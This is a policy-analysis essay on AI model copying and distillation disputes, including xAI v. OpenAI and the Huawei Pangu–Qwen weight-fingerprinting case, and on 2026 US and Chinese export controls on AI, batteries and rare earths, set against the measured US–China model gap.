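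xAI then rewrote its complaint around a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI had already denied that any such presentation took place. On 15 June, Lin dismissed the case for good. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about their earlier work, and that such questions don't show that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential.

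At this stage of an American lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Lin could therefore rule that xAI had no adequate case against OpenAI without deciding whether Li took the code. The FBI was investigating Li separately. Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have found it hard to show that OpenAI had used its secrets, a problem the law firm Beck Reed Riden discusses in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A training method leaves few traces that outsiders can recognise in a finished model, and a rival may have found the same method independently.

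Both companies based their arguments on who was ahead. xAI said OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and so wanted the methods behind Grok 4, released in July 2025. OpenAI's lawyers replied that OpenAI didn't need anyone's secrets, least of all those of a company "failing in the marketplace". These claims are compatible, since a company can lead overall and be behind in one technique. Each side also stood to gain from its own version, and the court didn't have to choose between them.

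The case also offers some evidence on security. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI (2025) alleged that xAI had employees use personal messaging apps on their own devices for work, and kept sending company information to some people after they left. This is an opponent's claim, but xAI's controls also seem weak in its own account, in which Li was able to move source code to a personal account. Google failed to stop Linwei Ding from doing something similar, so xAI may not have been unusual. The filings do not describe OpenAI's defences in comparable detail.

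If OpenAI did receive secrets from xAI, the case would count against a simple version of the idea that trailing firms copy leading ones, because the stronger firm would have copied the weaker and perhaps less guarded one. The evidence that OpenAI received anything is very weak, but there is better evidence that an engineer took something. An engineer changing jobs may copy files for his own reasons, such as to impress a new employer or save himself work, whether or not that employer is behind.

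### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub claiming that Huawei had derived it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller Alibaba model. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, which means copying the weights of an ordinary model into a larger one made of many specialised parts and then training the larger model further.

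Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, looked for a fingerprint that would survive this extra training. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains four large grids of numbers, labelled Q, K, V and O, that help determine which parts of a text the model relates to one another. For each grid type M and each layer l, they measured how widely the numbers are spread:

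σ(M, l) = standard deviation of all the numbers in grid M at layer l

This gives four curves per model, each showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They rescaled every curve to the same average and variance, so that only its shape mattered, then calculated the correlation between the curves of two models. A correlation of 1 means the shapes match perfectly.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The analysis also included models with a known history. For example, a model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own older models kept much of the original's pattern.

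The result is suggestive, but other explanations are possible. Correlations within the Qwen family went as high as 0.9, so Pangu's average is not far outside the observed range. Each curve has only one point per layer, and smooth curves can resemble each other because two developers used similar designs and training methods. The paper is also careless in places. It gives Huawei's training data for Pangu as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another, and it speculates without evidence that the model's main developers knew of misconduct.

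Later work makes HonestAGI's method more credible. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared several ways of detecting copied weights on a common benchmark, and HonestAGI's was 99.6% accurate. That makes it less likely that HonestAGI simply picked a measure on which Pangu looked bad. But they also trained small models on the same data from different random starting points and found that these could develop similar attention features without sharing any weights. Shared training data might therefore explain some of the resemblance between Pangu and Qwen. Zhang and Goldstein listed Pangu among models of unclear origin.

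Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation the day after the paper appeared. The lab said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The critics had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code, zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the business site TMTPost. Huawei said it had used open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That would explain the notice, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing the model's weights. HonestAGI's paper later disappeared from GitHub, and no court or independent body has ruled on the dispute.

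Alibaba was the stronger developer of language models at the time, so the follower allegedly copied the leader. This fits the motive Yoon and colleagues suggested, which was that Huawei was under pressure to show quickly what its own chips could do and would have saved time by starting from a good existing model. Copying that model would not have brought Huawei level with Alibaba, because Alibaba had already released the newer Qwen3 models.

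Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B for anyone to download, so even if HonestAGI is right, Huawei took nothing that Alibaba was trying to withhold. Huawei is accused of hiding where its model came from. The case can therefore help show which firm wanted the other's work, but not whether better security would have prevented the alleged copying.

There is little documented copying between other Chinese laboratories. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that once one Chinese developer has extracted abilities from an American model, the others can freely distil them from that developer's model, but it gives no example. It also observes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used similar methods to collect answers from Claude. They may have shared these methods or merely used the same resellers. Zhang and Goldstein's test result was consistent with Moonshot having trained Kimi K2 from scratch,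 but the test compares only weights, so it would not detect training on a rival's answers. Distillation between Chinese laboratories could be common without anyone having detected it.

### Whether copying follows the lead

| Case | Alleged or admitted copier | Who was ahead | Difference in security | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model outputs | xAI | OpenAI, at least when xAI started | Small, as both sold public access | Strong that it happened, weak on the amount |
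| xAI's code and methods | Engineers, allegedly for OpenAI | OpenAI overall, though xAI claimed better reasoning | xAI's controls were allegedly lax | Untested against Li, very weak against OpenAI |
| Alibaba's Qwen weights | Huawei | Alibaba | Irrelevant, as the weights were public | Suggestive but disputed |

In the best-supported case, a follower copied a leader, and Huawei allegedly did the same. This is what we would expect if the direction of copying depends on who leads, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and xAI's distillation is the only one that the company responsible has admitted.

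The way such cases become public also affects which direction the copying appears to run. A leading laboratory has the most reason to look for distillers among its customers and to complain about them, so distillation complaints will mostly accuse followers. Trade-secret suits are likely to accuse leaders more often, because engineers tend to leave struggling firms for successful ones, and the firm they leave sues the one that hired them. xAI's suit fits this pattern, and it would have looked much the same if OpenAI had wanted only to hire the engineers, not to obtain xAI's secrets. Musk's admission came out only because he had sued OpenAI over something else.

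Staff who change jobs carry knowledge both to and from newer laboratories. OpenAI noted in its answer that xAI's founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. They brought what they knew to xAI, and two years later some of xAI's staff moved to OpenAI. Much of this knowledge is general skill that an employee may lawfully use anywhere, and it is hard to separate from a former employer's secrets. The number of moves between firms is therefore weak evidence of who is copying whom.

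A leader may also want a single component that a weaker firm does better, as xAI claimed OpenAI did. Under the payoff rule, with the illustrative costs used earlier, theft would be worthwhile for a leader if it saved about 25 days of work. But a rich laboratory can get most of that benefit more safely by hiring the people who built the component to do similar work again. Lin's ruling that employers may ask candidates about their past work makes this easier. So a leader that wants a weaker rival's methods will often recruit the rival's staff rather than steal.

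None of the three cases involves a leader known to have copied a clearly less guarded follower, or a follower that tried and failed to copy a well-guarded leader. The two explanations would differ most in such cases. The evidence from inside each country is therefore better at showing that American firms will copy a domestic leader when they are behind than at showing how much security would change the direction of copying.

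## When Washington and Beijing moved to guard their models

Copying within one country does little to explain why a government or laboratory tightens its controls. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both restricted access to frontier AI, while several groups measured the gap between the two countries' models. If countries guard technology because of their position in the race, Beijing should have become more protective as Chinese models caught up.

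### The gap through 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, tracks how far the best Chinese models trail their American rivals. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the preceding year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. The June figure followed the success of GLM-5.2, a Z.AI model that topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model completes programming tasks on its own. By October the gap was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

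Stanford University's AI Index had put the American advantage at only 2.7% in March, smaller than any of Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, and called the gap "effectively closed". The two groups scored the models differently, so the gap almost certainly didn't triple between March and May. Each series can show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but a figure from one can't be compared with a figure from the other.

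A thief cares how long the follower would need to catch up, and a percentage doesn't measure that either. Estimates in months vary widely. In June, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the United States' lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two or three years, and that it had since narrowed to two or three months. The research group Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed by about seven months on average over several years, and at times by only four.

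The Epoch AI estimate appears in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), an article by the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026). Qi was reacting to the latest Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47 points, 28% below the leader.

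But Artificial Analysis had changed the test in late October. It added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and harder reasoning problems, and kept more of the questions private. On the previous version, the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world.

The mix of easy and hard tests in an index can greatly change the measured gap between two models. Suppose a leading model scores 98 on easy tests and 50 on hard ones, while a follower scores 95 and 30. On the easy tests alone, the follower is 3% behind. If hard tests make up half the index, the averages are 74 and 62.5, and the follower is 16% behind, although neither model has changed. Private questions can widen the gap further if a developer has tuned its model to the public ones.

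Qi considers the new index the better guide, because working alone on long, difficult tasks now matters more than answering knowledge questions. This is plausible, since Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, had already named as Chinese weaknesses demanding reasoning and tool use, both close to what Artificial Analysis added. The revision doesn't explain all of Kimi's fall, though, because the December ranking also includes newer American models. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.2 in November, after the revision. Kimi's rank also exaggerates how far behind it was, because three American companies held nearly all the places above it, some with more than one model.

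On a consistent measure, the gap narrowed from spring to early autumn. After October it may have widened, or the new tests may have revealed an existing difference. Qi suspects that American laboratories are pulling away because they use their own models to speed up research, but concedes that there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in pace. This uncertainty matters less for judging Beijing's motives, because the officials who drafted controls between June and October could see the narrowing figures, while the December index didn't exist yet.

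None of these measures covers models that developers have not released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have very good models in private. Chinese officials know more about those models than any outside tester does, so their view of the gap may have differed from the published one.

### American controls

Anthropic itself took the first major step in April, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

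The US government went further in June, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. telecomlive's *US just treated an AI model like a missile* dates the order to 13 June, four days after Fable's general release. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). By 8 July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable, after Anthropic added safeguards, but Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations.

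American officials worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse the models. That worry was about what the models could do, and it would have arisen whether the nearest rival was three months behind or twelve. But barring foreigners from a model achieves little once they have one as good, so the order depended on the American lead even if the lead wasn't the reason for it. Mythos had also opened a large lead in hacking while the general gap was closing, and the controls on hacking stayed in place longest.

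The companies' measures against distillation have more to do with who leads, since they keep followers from using the leader's work. Qi notes that in September Anthropic disclosed a larger extraction campaign than the one it had described in February, and that it introduced technical limits on the mass collection of Claude's reasoning. But Anthropic was responding to copying it had found, and a leader that adds protections only after being copied may have been careless the whole time it led.

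### Chinese controls

China's most prominent early step came in April, when the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had Chinese founders and had moved abroad. According to The Straits Times, the authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had left China had broken export control laws. In early June they issued broad new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. Beijing has also extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies.

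Over the following weeks the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and others to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open and unreleased ones, according to a Straits Times report citing three people familiar with the talks. One of them said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Later in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that training data and chip designs were also under discussion.

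On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with permission. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists the thresholds above which the rules for large models would apply, including 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, 2 trillion parameters (the model's weights), and a place in the global top ten in certain assessments.

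The draft is much milder than the July reports suggested. Foreigners could still use even restricted Chinese models through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send questions to a model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that a Chinese company would need permission to install such a model on servers abroad, with simpler licensing if it ran the computing centre itself. The ministry's spokesperson answered questions about the draft the same day, in a text published by Phoenix (凤凰网), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Companies that publish their technology as open source would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied. The spokesperson did not mention a national security offence for theft, or limits on who may fund start-ups.

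One part took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register before they sell any of the listed technologies to a foreign buyer, license them for use abroad or let a foreign entity take control of the company that owns them. The rule on foreign control would cover a sale like that of Manus. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open releases by 22 October, according to a state-media account quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December.

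Most of these measures make China less open without making its laboratories harder to hack. They limit what a company may sell, license or hand over by choice. The travel curbs may also protect against theft, since a researcher abroad can carry secrets or receive offers. Harsher punishment for theft would have been the clearest sign that Beijing expected foreigners to steal from its laboratories, but the only evidence that Beijing considered it is one anonymous source's account of a discussion.

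The draft would not prevent distillation either, because foreign developers could still query Chinese models. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing prefers to keep research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. Washington, by contrast, cut off access in June. Beijing may have left this route open because a country whose best models are behind has less to fear from distillation. But it also wants foreign customers, which would be a reason to allow access even if its models were ahead.

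### The order of events

| 2026 | Measured gap | American controls | Chinese controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2.7% (Stanford) | | |
| April | | Anthropic limits Mythos to selected organisations | Meta ordered to unwind its purchase of Manus |
| May | 9% (Bloomberg Intelligence) | | |
| June | 6% (Bloomberg Intelligence) | Foreign nationals barred from Fable and Mythos | New rules on overseas deals; talks with AI companies |
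| July | | Order on Fable lifted by 8 July | Talks continue |
| October | 3% (Bloomberg Intelligence) | | Draft export controls; registration begins |
| December | 28% (Artificial Analysis, revised index) | | |

The talks and the draft came while the gap was narrowing, as we would expect if Beijing was responding to its improving position. The Manus order in April, the first of the controls, fits less well because it may have come before China caught up. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures show China still far behind at that point, while Stanford's show it had nearly caught up.

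Another difficulty is that both countries tightened their controls in the same months. If each had acted only on its place in the race, a shrinking American lead should have made Washington less protective and Beijing more so. A change that affected both countries, such as the growing power of the models, explains the timing more easily. Beijing may also have been copying Washington, but its rules on overseas deals can't have been a response to the American order of 13 June because they appeared before it.

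### Why Beijing acted

The design of the October draft is the best evidence that position mattered. One of its thresholds is a place in the global top ten, so controls would reach more Chinese models as they rise in the rankings. DIGITIMES put this threshold in the headline of its analysis, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson also promised to take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced. When China added battery technologies to the same catalogue in 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took it as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them.

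Chinese commentators gave a similar reason. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted analysts who said that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports it as well, so it must keep core technologies from leaking out. Cui Fan, a professor of international economics and business in Beijing, said the catalogue would stop others from "cherry-picking" Chinese advances. This suggests that a country needn't lead overall to start guarding what it has. The term k represents this in the payoff rule, and it can be large for a rival of China even while China is behind.

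The ranking threshold may catch few models, however. No Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's December index. The draft doesn't specify which rankings count, and Reuters reported that they could concern use or efficiency as well as performance. Chinese models would certainly qualify by use. In the month before China Daily's October article, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 Flash was third. A threshold based on use could restrict cheap, popular models but not stronger, less popular ones, so the controls would depend more on commercial success than on leading in capability.

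Fear of American hacking models may also have motivated Beijing. Two of the people who described the summer talks said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has said publicly that China needs its own Mythos. The timing is consistent with this motive, since the talks began within about two months of Mythos's restricted release. The draft also bans the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restricts technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

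But keeping Chinese hacking technology at home does not stop an American model from breaking into Chinese systems. A government afraid of Mythos would probably improve its cyber defences and develop something comparable, which it might then want to keep secret too. The ministry's stated concern was instead that non-state groups or malicious actors could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure. Global Times reports that the draft also restricts voiceprint recognition and the design of three-dimensional AI chips, which neither fear explains.

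Those items fit better with a general preference for control. The spokesperson called the revision routine and pointed out that the ministry has adjusted the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. The new draft covers biotechnology and solar power as well as AI. It also bans the export of large models trained on sensitive national data, which Beijing would have reason to protect however Chinese developers ranked. But a preference this old can't by itself explain why Beijing moved to restrict large models in 2026 and not two years earlier, so something must have made them seem worth controlling.

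Retaliation is a weaker explanation. The talks that led to the draft started before Bessent threatened sanctions in July. On 21 October, after the draft had appeared, the Commerce Ministry opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Li [李], 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*).

### Why the models stayed open

President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July that China must encourage open source, openness and sharing. Some observers concluded that he had settled the matter in favour of open models, but Graham Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), he notes that Xi turned next to security and control, and that the language of "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, before modern language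 models existed.

Chinese companies' actions afterwards are more informative than the speech. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a week after the draft controls, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that anyone could now download it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is in the three-trillion-parameter class, well above the draft's threshold of two trillion. Moonshot therefore made China's best publicly known model available worldwide just after Beijing had proposed to restrict exports of models that size. The draft permits this by granting open releases an automatic licence, which a government determined to keep its best technology at home would not have offered.

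Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights and said it had reduced the model's hacking skills. The change fits the official worry about misuse, although a company that publishes a model worldwide has its own reasons to avoid blame for what people do with it. Beijing could have stopped the release but didn't, which suggests that hacking was not its overriding concern. Webster made the same inference about the earlier Kimi K3 and other open models, since the government could prevent companies from publishing weights and chose not to.

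Being behind gives China good reasons to keep releasing its models openly. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that China cannot match American computing hardware and compensates by releasing models that developers elsewhere improve. Webster adds that Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve their users while training the next model. Customers who download the weights supply their own hardware. Open release also attracts investment and talent, and puts pressure on the prices American laboratories can charge. China would need these benefits less if it had a clear lead and enough chips.

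Some signs suggest how Beijing might then behave. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system in which developers of basic open tools would only have to file a notice, while the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from leaving the country or kept unpublished. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary of the proposal. In the 2025 forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese AI research becomes more secretive while China is still behind. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that government support had contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open models but was not guaranteed to continue.

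Most plausibly, a Chinese government already inclined towards control acted once its AI technology became valuable enough to protect, and alarm over Mythos made it act sooner. China's rising position seems to have influenced which technologies it listed, but hasn't yet led Beijing to close off its best models. The final catalogue could provide a better test. If rank is what matters, the December index gives officials a reason to relax the thresholds, or at least to leave them unchanged. If they instead tighten the rules for open models after Chinese developers have apparently fallen further behind, that would be hard to attribute to a Chinese lead.

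## Batteries and rare earths, where China leads

Beijing drafted its export controls on AI models only in 2026, but it was already guarding two industries that China dominates. One makes lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, a cheap and safe type used in electric cars. The other processes rare earths, a group of 17 metals needed for strong magnets. The general openness of the United States and China is about the same here as in AI, but in these industries China leads.

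### The size of the lead

China has over 95% of the world's capacity for making LFP and similar battery materials, according to a former industry official cited by Evertiq (2025). Chinese companies held 67% of the global market for electric vehicle batteries. *China's battery giants* (Smajic, 2026) ranks Ningde-based CATL as the world's largest battery maker. BYD, another Chinese company, had 14.4% of the world market in the first half of 2026.

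China controls over 90% of rare earth smelting and separation capacity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Fires Up Advanced Magnet Fortress as Pentagon Ban Looms* (2026). Its revenue from rare earth exports rose 53.5% in the first eight months of 2026 even though volumes fell, because its export restrictions had driven up prices.

Foreign carmakers pay Chinese companies to show them how to make lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries. This is stronger evidence of China's lead in knowledge than its share of production, which could also come from subsidies or cheap power. The lead is fairly recent. *Chinese restrictions threaten Europe's hopes of absorbing battery tech*, from the Berlin research institute MERICS, credits BYD and CATL with pioneering these batteries, but John Goodenough's laboratory at the University of Texas had identified the material in the 1990s.

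### Export controls

| Date | What China controls | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Exports of seven rare earths, including two used in high-performance magnets | In force |
| July 2025 | Technology for making LFP and similar cathodes and for extracting lithium | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, high-energy batteries, cathode and graphite materials | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
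| July 2026 | Transfers of controlled technology through overseas investment, including by sending or training staff | In force |
| September 2026 | Foreign travel by people who break the technology export rules | In force |

The July 2025 measure is the clearest case of a leader protecting know-how. Chinese companies now need a licence to take abroad their methods for making the cathode, a battery's positive electrode. The commerce ministry said it added the control because the technology was increasingly used in sensitive fields, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). Trivium China expected the licences to help Chinese companies keep their advantage (*MofCom restricts battery cathode, gallium extraction tech exports*, 2025). The same revision stopped controlling traditional Chinese building techniques, according to CSET's translation,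 *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*.

The October 2025 controls went much further. Exporters immediately needed permission to export technology for mining, smelting and processing rare earths, and Chinese citizens needed approval to do such mining work abroad, according to Australian Mining Review's *China tightens rare earth exports, cracks down on information*. From 1 December, foreign companies would also have needed a Chinese licence to export goods made with Chinese rare earth technology or materials, even in sales involving no Chinese company. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States has long controlled semiconductors in the same way. Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies* (2025) lists the controlled battery items,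 including lithium-ion batteries storing at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram and the equipment to produce controlled goods.

Beijing paused these measures for a year in November 2025, after Xi and Trump met in South Korea and before the rule for foreign companies took effect. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by two months while trade talks continued, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has separately suspended until 27 January a near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, along with stricter checks on graphite, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

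A government that only wanted to keep followers from learning would be unlikely to trade its controls for lower tariffs. Michigan Public's *China curbs rare earth exports, raising stakes before Trump-Xi talks* (2025) cites analysts who thought the October measures were meant to gain leverage before the summit. But Beijing kept the cathode licences throughout the truce, which suggests that it wants to keep battery know-how to itself and sees the October controls more as a bargaining tool. The distinction isn't strict, because the pause also covers some rare earth processing technology.

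Beijing has also targeted American companies that are trying to catch up. On 22 June 2026 it put ten of them, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, on its export control list. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes this as retaliation for Washington's longer list of Chinese military companies. It calls the move largely symbolic for magnet exports, but says it could delay American rare earth projects and raise their cost. Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, adds that China restricted 46 firms from government procurement at the same time. The US ambassador, David Perdue, complained that Beijing now penalises companies for seeking other suppliers, according to China Money Network's *China Tightens Control Over Rare Earth Industry, US Envoy Warns* (2026).

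This evidence fits the position explanation fairly well. Beijing required export licenses for battery methods once Chinese companies were ahead in them, and Washington restricts advanced chips, where American companies and their allies lead. A generally secretive government might restrict any technology, regardless of who led in it.

### Technicians and foreign spies

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that China's commerce ministry had asked rare earth companies for lists of their technical specialists. According to Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Rare Earth Controls... Collecting Even Technicians' Personal Information*, the lists covered each specialist's expertise, education and research experience so that the ministry could track them to prevent leaks. Some had to hand their passports to their employers or local authorities. TrendForce's *China's New Rare Earth Rules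 Reportedly Target Experts, Curb Overseas Travel* relayed the same report, so both accounts depend on the Journal's unnamed sources.

Later laws make the report easier to believe. Article 13 of China's 2026 regulation on outbound investment, translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, bars investors from transferring banned technology by sending technicians abroad, training people there or guiding them remotely. They need permission to transfer restricted technology, including the cathode methods, in these ways. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported that, since September 2026, the authorities can also stop citizens from leaving China who have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security.

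In July 2025, China's Ministry of State Security also accused foreign intelligence agencies of working with "domestic lawbreakers" to steal rare earths, according to ThePrint's *China's spy agency attacks foreign efforts to 'steal' rare earths* (2025). The ministry did not name a country. Newsday describes smugglers who repackaged and relabelled metals to hide their Chinese origin, so the ministry was accusing foreigners of taking materials, not methods. Smugglers have also taken restricted American chips into China. In both cases the goods went to buyers that the leading country was trying to exclude, as the position explanation predicts, though the rare earth accusation comes only from the Chinese ministry.

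### How Western companies try to catch up

Ford is backing a $3 billion battery plant in Marshall, Michigan, and paying the Chinese company CATL for technology and support, with CATL owning no share of the plant, according to Caixin Global (2026). This arrangement avoids the political trouble that Chinese ownership would cause in the United States.

Semafor's *China imposes restrictions on EV technology exports* (2025) reports that European governments hoped to build their own industries by attracting Chinese battery makers instead of reinventing the technology. The carmaker Stellantis, for example, announced a joint venture with CATL in December 2024 to make LFP batteries in Zaragoza, Spain. Such plans now depend partly on Chinese export licences.

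Washington has turned to subsidies for rare earths. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China tightens rare earths export controls ahead of US trade talks* reports that the Trump administration has been buying stakes in critical mineral projects and made a deal with MP Materials in July 2025 to develop an American supply chain from mine to magnet. There is little public evidence that Western companies have recruited many Chinese rare earth engineers, although the reported passport rules would make such recruitment hard.

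### The CNCERT accusations

On 18 December 2024 CNCERT, China's national centre for responding to cyber incidents, accused a suspected US intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese companies. CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber center points finger at U.S. over alleged cyberattacks* describes one victim as a designer of advanced materials and the other as a large company in "smart energy" and digital information, whose mail server the intruders entered in May 2023 through flaws in Microsoft Exchange. CNCERT named neither the companies nor the agency. It calls itself non-governmental, but China Daily has reported that the industry ministry leads it.

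CNCERT published more evidence in two investigative reports on 17 January 2025, according to Global Times' *Two investigative reports show recent cyberattacks on Chinese tech firms* (2025). CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* (2025) gives the technical details of the attack on the materials company. On 19 August 2024 the intruders used a flaw in its document management system to steal an administrator's password. In November they used the system's software updates to plant malicious programs on 276 computers. These programs searched for files containing keywords related to the company's work, using different keywords each time, and sent 4.98 gigabytes of material abroad.

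The evidence that the intruders were American is mostly circumstantial. They worked mainly between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Beijing time, on weekdays and not on major American holidays. CNCERT converted those hours to 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern Standard Time, which is an hour too late for November, when the files were taken. The corrected hours still resemble an American working day, but people in Canada and much of Latin America work at similar times, and intruders can choose their hours to mislead investigators. The proxy addresses were in countries such as Germany and Romania, and the back door was a widely used open-source tool, so neither points to a particular agency.

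The keywords are better evidence of what the intruders wanted, because they suggest the intruders already knew what the company did and were looking for its technical work. But materials research can have military uses, and CNCERT did not say whether either company worked on batteries or rare earths.

The NSA and US Cyber Command did not immediately respond to CyberScoop, and SC Media's *China accuses US of cyberespionage against tech firms* noted that the State Department had not acknowledged the allegations. Beijing had a reason to make the allegations then, since American officials were publicly blaming China for a major intrusion into telephone networks. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*, observed that the accusation was one of several Chinese bodies had made over two years, after long being the accused.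 An American operation is plausible, but the published evidence can't establish it.

Later remarks by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, add evidence of American interest in Chinese companies. In Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), he said the agency would help American companies maintain "a decisive technological advantage" in AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries. American companies have no such advantage in LFP batteries. In September 2026 he told a security conference that competition with China required different intelligence targets, according to MeriTalk. China Military's *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) paraphrases him as treating information held by Chinese AI, semiconductor and biotechnology companies as fair game for the CIA.

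CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) also interpreted his remarks as implying that American agencies were spying on China. China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington stop, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). In a text that 凤凰网 published, the ministry accused Washington of ignoring its own rule against commercial spying.

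The Chinese accounts of the 2026 speech don't mention batteries, which should be among the CIA's top targets if it chooses them by where American industry is furthest behind. The United States leads in two of the fields the accounts do mention, AI and semiconductors. American spying on Chinese companies may therefore have more to do with military worries, or with individual Chinese advances, than with catching up.

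### Why a battery is harder to copy than a model

Someone who steals a model's weights can run them on suitable chips within months. A stolen recipe for battery cathodes is much less useful without a factory, suppliers of sufficiently pure materials, and workers who know how to limit defects. People learn much of that skill by doing the work and could not fully write it down. This is probably why Ford pays CATL for support as well as technology, and why Chinese law restricts training and remote guidance.

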